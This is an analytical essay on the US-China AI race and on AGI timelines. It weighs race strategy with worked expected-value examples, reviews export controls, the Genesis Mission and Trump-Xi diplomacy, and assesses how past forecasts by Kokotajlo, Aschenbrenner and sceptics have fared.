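Slowing China widens the American lead without requiring American companies to be less careful, so people who fear losing control of AI can support it too. Dario Amodei, for example, wants both tight chip controls and mandatory safety testing. Chips are the obvious target because Taiwan makes a large share of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. There is some evidence that chip controls work. In a debate at Johns Hopkins University, which IT Brief New Zealand reported, Lindsay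 Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us," and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

### When racing is worth the risk

A worked example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the lead lasting. Score the future 100 if the United States leads in AI, *r* if China leads, and 0 if humans lose control of AI altogether. If the United States races, suppose that there is a 20% chance that humans lose control, and that otherwise it has an 80% chance of leading. If it takes more care, suppose that the chance of losing control is only 5%, but its chance of leading falls to 50%. The expected scores are:

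- Racing: 0.80 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2*r*) = 64 + 0.16*r*
- Taking care: 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5*r*) = 47.5 + 0.475*r*

Racing scores higher than taking care if *r* is below about 52. Someone who thinks Chinese AGI would mean permanent tyranny might set *r* at 10, which gives racing about 66 and taking care about 52. Someone who expects any lead to fade within a year or two might set it at 90, which gives racing about 78 and taking care about 90. The two could give a president opposite advice even if they agreed on every probability.

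The example also assumes that China behaves the same way whatever the United States does. Suppose instead that American racing makes China race harder, so that the American chance of leading is 60% instead of 80% and the chance of losing control rises to 30%. Racing then scores 0.70 × (60 + 0.4*r*), or 42 + 0.28*r*, which is worse than taking care for every value of *r* from 0 to 100.

An official who sets *r* at 0 thinks that losing to China would be as bad as extinction caused by losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 warning in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Schmidt and Wang had themselves helped to frame AI as a race with China. Schmidt chaired the commission that told Washington in 2021 that it was unprepared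 to compete, and Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

### Why a lead might not last

Suppose the leading country is six months ahead. If takeoff is slow, the follower reaches the same point six months later, but the leader is still about six months ahead. This gives the leader an advantage, as it would in any competitive industry. The leader becomes dominant only if each gain speeds up the next, so that the gap grows, or if it uses its six months to disable the follower.

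In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that to disable China, the United States would have to conquer it, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation. They think that politicians who want this should say so, instead of talking about winning a race. Rendall and colleagues write that China might start a preventive war if it expected the United States to gain such a lead, although they doubt that a nuclear power would attack another one over a technology that officials still consider science fiction.

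Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the gap would grow, because knowledge about AI leaks quickly. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. But the release showed that the method could work at scale, and DeepSeek published a reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own models on the answers. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, likewise finds that open models consistently catch up with the frontier within months.

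This evidence is strong for AI as companies have sold it so far, but weaker for a fast takeoff. DeepSeek learned from o1 because OpenAI released it. A company whose AI was automating AI research might well keep the model for internal research, where nobody could question it through a fake account. China would then have to steal the model, which the AI Futures Project thinks it probably could.

Arbel and Tokson say that self-improving AI is the only thing that might give one country a lasting lead. But they argue that returns to research usually diminish and that power supply will become the bottleneck, which favours China. They overstate China's advantage by writing that it added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole US grid has. It added about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of the US total. Their broader argument depends on diminishing returns, which forecasters disagree about.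 If Kokotajlo is right that a runaway loop of self-improvement is more likely than not, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. But he also thinks that nobody would control the result, so the country that came first would gain nothing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

### The case that the race is a story

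Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) was an early criticism of portraying AI development as a race. The paper is dated November 2017, four months after China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. They expected a real race to encourage developers to cut corners on safety and to increase the risk of war. They also thought that talking about a race could do damage before anyone was racing, and they asked AI researchers to describe their work in ways that would encourage cooperation.

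Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote this about four years before short timelines began to reach White House staff. American defence and technology companies were already warning about Chinese AI by then, so the forecasts can't have created the idea of a race with China, though they may have made it more extreme.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim argue in *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper, that officials' belief in imminent AGI turned ordinary rivalry with China into an emergency. They also set out much of the argument in Transformer. In January 2025, Axios reporters described private conversations in which senior Biden officials tied every AI decision to stopping China from reaching AGI first. The paper also blames companies that found the China argument useful in lobbying.

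Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues think some people who promote the idea believe it and others may be exaggerating, much as American politicians exaggerated the Soviet missile lead in the late 1950s.

Arbel and Tokson explain how a false story about a race could become true. American officials announce a race for dominance and restrict China's supply of chips. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants to dominate them, so they spend more on AI. Americans then cite this spending as proof of the race. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look like threats to the other.

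Some evidence suggests this is happening with chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as feeding each other, and Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. The evidence about AGI is much thinner. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. This is one person's remark, and it doesn't show that Beijing changed any policy.

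The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks the competition is real and describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Both races could exist even if only the companies are racing to AGI, because the countries could be competing over chips, exports and weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes this distinction, and says that most of the companies in the AGI race are American and are mainly racing each other.

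### What Washington did

American policy since 2022 contains plenty of race acceleration, but most of the official reasons did not mention AGI.

| Measure | Date | Scale | Was AGI an official reason? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | October 7, 2022 | Advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | No, officials cited weapons, surveillance and military modernisation | In force after several changes |
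| Commission's AGI program | November 19, 2024 | No cost estimate | Yes | Congress did not create it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | House vote, May 2025 | All 50 states | No | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| AI Action Plan | July 23, 2025 | More than 90 federal actions | No, officials cited "global dominance" in AI | Still the administration's strategy |
| Genesis Mission | November 24, 2025 | 17 national laboratories | No, officials cited science and a technology race | Under way |
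| Order against state AI laws | December 11, 2025 | Lawsuits and limits on some broadband grants | No | Some states are pressing ahead |

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States should no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips and must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Export controls on chips sold to China followed three weeks later. They applied to chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold Chinese customers versions with slower links. The administration closed this loophole in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed criterion, and in December 2024 it restricted the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

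Biden's last rule, issued in January 2025, went furthest. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and, for the first time, restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. This looks much more like a policy from officials who expected AGI soon, because it treated the trained model itself as a strategic asset and came after they had, according to Transformer, become worried about AGI.

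Trump cancelled that rule in May 2025. In December he said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than any it could legally sell there before, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Some of Trump's advisers did not believe AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning the race as getting the world to use American technology, and thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

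Beliefs about AGI therefore seem to have affected what kind of race Washington ran. Officials who expected AGI wanted to deny China chips, while officials who didn't wanted to sell chips widely and remove rules at home. Rendall and colleagues point out that the repeated loosening of controls is hard to reconcile with a government determined to race to AGI. But the White House has not settled on either policy. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the White House tightened the chip restrictions again just before Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in November 2026.

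The clearest call for an AGI race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. Its first recommendation in 2024 was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. It wanted Congress to offer long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies the highest priority. Congress didn't adopt the proposal. It took a much smaller step in a defence law signed in December 2025, which told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study very advanced AI, including AGI.

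In the order creating the Genesis Mission, Trump repeated the commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project, calling for similar urgency, but did not adopt the commission's goal of AGI. He told the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and data, train scientific AI models on them, and show within 270 days that the system worked on at least one problem. The subjects included fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The department announced about $320 million of investment in December 2025, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion, 250 times as much, on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. The mission may help America compete in science, but it is too small and too broad to be a national race to AGI.

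The administration's Action Plan proposed faster permits for data centres, more government use of AI and the removal of rules that might slow the industry. It also suggested steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. The stated goal, which a country can pursue with or without AGI, was to have the largest AI "ecosystem", because whoever had it would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

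Race framing affected safety most directly in the Pentagon. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI faster, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson quote this as an example of the attitude they fear. Hegseth was writing about military AI in general, but he still accepted less reliable AI in exchange for speed, as critics of race framing had predicted.

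Supporters of the ban on state AI laws argued that 50 sets of rules would help China win. The Senate removed the ban anyway, with nearly every Republican voting against it. Trump then tried to achieve something similar by executive order, telling the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, September 2026) reported that California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois were pressing ahead despite the order. Fear of China was widespread in Congress, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a leading Democrat as well as Republicans on the need to win. But not all members accepted that winning required fewer rules.

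### Trump and Xi in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, as American AI companies were offering to slow down, Xi came to Washington for a summit with Trump. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to a report linked from KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. But on September 26, shortly after Xi left, Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). He also said that people who wanted to slow AI were trying to stop American progress. On September 29, the day of his accord with the AI companies, he said that working with Xi to govern AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese companies.

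Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead over China would give the United States time to work on safety. According to Mills, Trump put the American lead at about a year, which would allow some of that time, but he treated the lead as a reason not to slow down at all. His response supports Rendall and colleagues, who had criticised Aschenbrenner for assuming that a leading America would care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose. A different president might choose differently.

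Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, while Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry recorded that Trump had also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no specific mechanism. BigGo Finance reported that the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not explain them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained unsettled.

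Trump has therefore refused joint rules but not all contact, and the channel agreed in September could still produce results. It is also unclear how much Xi would have to give up for the cooperation he calls for. A country that is behind gains when the country ahead slows down, and Xi would welcome an end to the chip controls. His calls for cooperation are better evidence that China isn't presenting itself as racing than that it would accept limits on its own companies.

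### What China says and does about AGI

China's main blueprint for AI, the "AI+" initiative that the State Council issued in August 2025, sets targets for adoption and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government wants AI agents and devices that use AI to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it hopes to use them in factories, public services and research. Transformer compares the initiative with the Internet+ plan of 2015, which spread internet services through the economy.

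In its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, China promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording for a country said to be in an all-out race. The Chinese term for general artificial intelligence can also mean general-purpose AI, which sounds less dramatic. In a *People's Daily* article, China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies made countries richer over decades but did not give the first user permanent dominance.

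The state's actions mostly match these documents. Training the largest models takes enormous computing power, so a government racing to AGI would probably gather the country's best chips in a few projects. Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to do this. Chinese scientists also disagree about the route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that adding computing power to language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think that AGI will need a body.

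Some Chinese companies have much larger ambitions for AI than the state does. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a step on the way to superintelligence. Critics of the race narrative reply that these companies can't spend enough to meet those ambitions. Transformer points out that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

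That comparison makes China look weaker than it is, because Zhipu is a start-up and China's largest technology companies pay for AI from their own revenue. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. This is far more than Zhipu could raise, but less than Microsoft planned to spend in one year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a promise by the state-owned Bank of China of one trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for the AI industry. It also cites a report that Beijing had told its leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

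The travel advice suggests that Beijing values its AI researchers and fears losing secrets, but a government could have the same concerns about chip engineers. The public evidence supports the critics' claim that the Chinese state is not now racing to AGI. It doesn't support the stronger claim that China has no interest in leading the world in AI, since leading has been an official goal since 2017.

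### How quickly China could change course

People who want the United States to race can reply that China's current plans are poor evidence about its plans in 2028. Governments change their minds about AI quickly. Britain turned a taskforce meant to improve its competitiveness into a safety body within eight weeks, and Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes both American and Chinese AI strategy as "still nascent". Beijing could also pursue AGI in secret, in which case its five-year plans would not mention it.

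China's capabilities could change quickly as well. Putting AI in every factory requires power stations, data centres, chips and engineers, and China could later use many of these for an AGI project. DeepSeek responded to o1 within four months, which suggests that Chinese companies can adopt a new method quickly once they know it works. On this view, the AI+ plan doesn't rule out China joining a race to AGI later.

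This reply is a good reason to watch China closely but a weaker reason to race now. If AGI arrives by the end of 2028, Beijing has about two years to change its policy, gather chips that American export controls make scarce and train a frontier model. Stealing an American model would be much quicker, and racing would make the stolen model more capable. If AGI is 15 years away, China has plenty of time to change its mind, but the United States also has time to notice and respond.

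American behaviour may also affect what China decides. Werner (2024) warned in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that us-against-them framing gives China a reason to join a race, and Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to join one if the framing takes hold. They want the two countries to start with joint safety research, so that whoever builds superintelligence first is more likely to know how to control it. Limits on AI development would be harder to agree on, because each government would have to accept intrusive monitoring and better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on easily obtained hardware.

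## The view that the forecasts are unreliable and serve the AI industry

People who want more safety work and people who want a faster race both treat short timelines as a reason to act. A third group objects to the forecasts themselves, arguing that most AI researchers never expected AGI soon and that the people who predict it most loudly gain from being believed. These sceptics also think politicians who listen to the forecasters neglect the harm AI is already doing.

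### The sceptics' case

In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) put the case directly to policymakers, starting with the lack of an agreed definition of AGI. When Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, AGI was first defined as a system that could do basically anything a person does behind a computer, but better. By the end of the interview, it meant systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which Salvaggio thought would also describe a calculator. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested defining it as a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. With definitions this loose, a company can present almost any new product as a step towards AGI.

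The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate harm of data centres, arguing that people will never coordinate to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. Salvaggio calls it "generality debt" when officials put off hard decisions because they expect a future machine to make them. The institute also thinks that if AGI seems inevitable, governments have an excuse to do nothing about the AI people already use.

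In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why the promise of AGI lasts, when ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment within a few years. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined point, so nobody can check it now, and the uncertainty attracts investors. A vague promise is also easier to rebrand after a failure than a specific one, such as a promise to make insulin.

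This view fits talk of curing all diseases better than it fits short timelines, because forecasters with short timelines give dates, some of them soon enough to check. It could still be right if forecasters keep moving their dates, which their past forecasts would help show.

### What researchers were asked

Salvaggio and the AI Now Institute both rely on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025), a leading scientific society in the field. The survey received 475 responses, about 67% from people who worked mainly in universities and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of the respondents were students. Of those asked, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Salvaggio also reports that 77% would rather prioritize AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue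 AGI directly.

Neither question was about when AGI would arrive. A researcher could think that scaling alone would fail and still expect AGI by 2030 through a new method. Salvaggio's title therefore goes beyond what the survey found, though it was probably true. In the much larger Grace survey of 2023, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues point out that the median had been 2060 only a year earlier.

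More recent surveys have asked when AI will gain specific abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that used METR's time horizons. Respondents estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median date was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) and 2037 among the public.

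The experts' answers imply that progress will slow sharply. The 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours by the middle of 2030 would then take only 1.2 more doublings in three and a half years. In November, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The two horizons may grow at different rates, but the gap is very large.

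This panel of experts has often been too cautious where events have tested its forecasts. In an earlier round, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at most a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. People using AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

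The sceptics were right that most researchers did not expect AGI soon. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because many similar researchers underestimated what AI would do in the next year or two. But forecasting results on a programming test is very different from forecasting AGI, and skill at one may not carry over to the other. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people with short and long timelines predicted that year's results about equally well.

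### The record of past dates

Older predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them, in which experts did no better than amateurs and tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked. Because the predicted date kept moving back, these forecasts gave little information about when AGI would arrive.

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have brought AGI closer. On Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The expected wait fell from about 50 years to about seven, but it would have stayed at 50 if the date had moved back a year every year. Metaculus uses an easier definition of AGI than many researchers do, so the date itself may be too early.

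Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast dates are the best documented. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists them back to 2018, though some of the earliest are reconstructed from answers to other questions. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds the change made in April.

| When Kokotajlo gave the forecast | Median date for AGI |
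|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 (for a "point of no return") |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |

An official who planned around Kokotajlo's median forecast would have changed the deadline five times in the fifteen months to April 2026. In November Kokotajlo moved his median earlier again. He gave reasons for the changes, such as new time-horizon results, and a forecaster who never changed his mind would be worse. But nobody could plan a budget around a date that moves this much.

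*AI 2027* includes numerical predictions about 2025, so it can be checked in more detail. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The scenario predicted a score of 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

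The authors graded their own work, which gave them some freedom to favor themselves, but they chose the method that produced the lower figure. Averaging across categories gave 65%, while averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. They rejected the second method because they thought it gave too much weight to computing power. In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

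At 65% of the predicted pace, an event expected in 24 months would happen in about 37, roughly a year late, which is a small error for a short forecast. The scenario's worst miss in the August grading was its prediction about the public, because the survey the forecasters had chosen showed no rise in how much people thought about AI. The scenario also predicted that China's government would bring its AI companies together in one national effort by mid-2026, and the forecasters saw no sign that this had happened. The China section, which best supported the case for a race, has held up less well than the sections about technology.

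Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts have had a similar reception. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of his main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fall far behind. This error matters for his argument about China, because a country can't easily keep its lead if rivals can download comparable models a few months later.

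### The sceptics' own predictions

Sceptics also made claims that can now be checked. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, gave several reasons to doubt that AGI would arrive by 2027. He argued that language models could not reason and only matched patterns in their training data. His best evidence was ARC, a set of abstract puzzles designed so that memorising would not help. The best model scored 43% in July 2024, while people averaged 84%.

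OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, about six weeks after his article. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Sarma and colleagues ask whether such scores come from better abstract reasoning or better tricks for this kind of puzzle. That is a fair question about any single test, but Kannegieter had presented ARC as a test of the reasoning AGI would need, and models have now passed it.

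In 2025, the AI Now Institute claimed that AI cannot create and can only "reflect, compress, even remix" what people have made. That claim also looks less credible now, because there was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy.

Kannegieter's point about reliability has held up better. He wrote that a research assistant that invents things even occasionally is useless, because it then builds on its inventions. Ramez Naam's data on real work inside OpenAI and Google support this, as does METR's low opinion of the evaluations that AI models designed. Kannegieter's other warning, that good public training data might run out by about 2028, is still unresolved.

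Gary Marcus, one of the industry's best-known critics, made the boldest prediction. In late 2025, after Kokotajlo said his date was now around 2030, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". That term ends in January 2029, so Marcus may yet be right. But he was much more certain than Kokotajlo, who had never given 2027 more than an even chance. Marcus also counted Kokotajlo as a convert to his view, but within months Kokotajlo's date was moving earlier again.

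### Who gains from the belief

The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into the data centres and computing power that the largest companies depend on. It cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft's contract defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. Kannegieter pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund based on his own forecast. By August 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion.

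According to a 2026 New Yorker report, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. An official who looked into the claim found no evidence that the Chinese project existed, and there is no sign that the government provided the money. If the account is accurate, the head of an AI company was using AGI and competition with China to ask for public money four years before short timelines began to reach White House staff.

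Companies have since spent much more on influencing politicians. OpenAI spent about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta about $26 million. These totals cover everything the companies lobbied about, not just AGI.

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), raised $125 million in money and pledges in 2025. Its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one light set of national rules to replace state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stricter rules.

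This money is good evidence that the industry wants to shape policy, but most of the spending doesn't depend on AGI being near. The usual argument for overriding state laws is that a patchwork of rules would let China win, and a lobbyist can make that argument without predicting when AGI will arrive. OpenAI made it in March 2025, when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and warned that China would win if American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted material. Some of the officials most friendly to the industry, such as David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI altogether. Forecasts of near-term AGI can also hurt a company that wants to avoid regulation, because they give legislators a reason to regulate.

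Some of the people giving the warnings gave up or risked their own money to do so, which is very hard to explain as marketing. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to speak out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back the shares.

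Sceptics reasonably answer that a sincere warning can still help the industry. The AI Now Institute writes that people who fear extreme risks have done as much as anyone to speed up AI development, because their warnings make flawed products sound all-powerful. Marcus called scenarios such as *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, although its authors worked for neither company. This argument is about the effects of a warning, so showing that Coxon and Kokotajlo meant what they said does not refute it. The argument also does not show that they were wrong, because a forecast can help a company raise money and still be accurate.

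### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

Critics such as Deborah Raji feared that talk of extinction would distract from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

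These results, published in 2025, are the best direct evidence available, and they count against the idea that attention to one problem crowds out attention to another. But they measure what people feel just after reading a headline. Members of Congress have limited staff and can hold only so many hearings, so attention to one problem could still take time away from another.

The legislative record shows little sign of this. In April 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. No federal bill on catastrophic risk had become law by December 2026. Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with discrimination and fraud as well as dangerous models.

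The evidence for crowding out is better inside the government testing institutes. When Britain and the United States renamed theirs in 2025, they dropped work on bias but kept work on dangerous capabilities. But the officials disliked the work on bias for political reasons, and would probably have dropped it even if nobody had mentioned AGI. Concern about extreme risks may have given them a respectable reason for doing so.

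Salvaggio worries that a focus on AGI turns political questions into technical ones and so leaves out groups such as trade unions, even though AGI is supposed to transform work. Experiments can't easily test this, but Buchanan's account of the Biden White House gives it some support. Officials who expected very powerful AI within a few years talked to economists about jobs but produced no policy.

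### What a missed date costs

*AI 2027* lost credibility in November 2025, when Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Marcus announced that the doomsday had "officially been postponed" and reported that Krishnan, then a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. The Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers followed with stories about an expert delaying his forecast of the end of humanity.

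The AI Futures Project replied in January that some of these stories had exaggerated the change by comparing the scenario's single most likely year with a new median. It said some had also treated the output of a model with Eli Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. The authors admitted that they had not displayed their old medians prominently.

The scenario's team had also made the mistake easy by keeping 2027 in the title. Co-author Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten alongside the scenario, that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. The team kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change". The date in the title got the vice president's attention, but it also gave opponents a specific deadline to mock.

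Losing the argument this way does further harm, because an official who has publicly dismissed imminent AGI, as Krishnan did, has a reason to ignore the next forecast. By April 2026 the authors' dates were moving earlier again, and their November forecast was earlier still, so the original title may yet look reasonable.

### Measures that don't need a date

Policymakers can rely less on forecasts by choosing measures that are worth taking whenever AGI arrives. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought about 80 people from government, industry and research to the US Capitol, including two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) calls the result a set of "no-regrets" actions. Participants disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and several said past forecasts had been unreliable. They still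 agreed that government should be able to test models for itself, practise its response to AI emergencies and have a trusted channel for companies to report incidents. They also discussed a coordination centre modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, and doubted that a Manhattan Project for AI would work.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, paid for the event, so a sceptic could fairly distrust the guest list. But the proposals are modest, and most would also help with the harms AI causes now.

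Sarma and colleagues divide policies in a similar way, into those that make sense on any timeline and those that make sense only on some. A government testing centre is the clearest example of the first kind. If AGI arrives in 2028, the centre will have staff who know how to examine a dangerous model. If it arrives in 2050, the centre will have spent the years before finding security flaws in products people were using, as the American one did with ChatGPT Agent. If the centre costs $100 million a year and the flaws it finds would have cost $200 million, it pays for itself even if AGI never comes.

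Kokotajlo's proposal to cut AI research to about a tenth of companies' computing power is an example of the second kind. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the limit costs $100 billion a year in delayed medicines and growth, and that it prevents $2 trillion of harm if automated AI research arrives while it is in force. The limit is then worthwhile only if the chance of arrival is above 5% a year. Kokotajlo's forecast gives even odds by the end of 2028, two years away, which is about 29% a year if the chance is steady, so someone who accepts it should support the limit. The Grace survey's median of 2047 is about 3% a year on the same assumption, so someone who accepts that estimate should oppose the limit, even if the two people agree about every cost.

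Policies that assume AGI is far off also depend on when it arrives. Sarma and colleagues include waiting to see what happens to jobs among these policies, because retraining programmes take years and a government that waits for unemployment to rise is relying on it rising slowly.

No-regrets measures have limits. Officials must still decide how large a testing centre should be, and one who expects AGI in 2028 will want many more staff by next summer than one who expects it in 2047. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. Rules written too early can burden start-ups more than large companies, and nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented.

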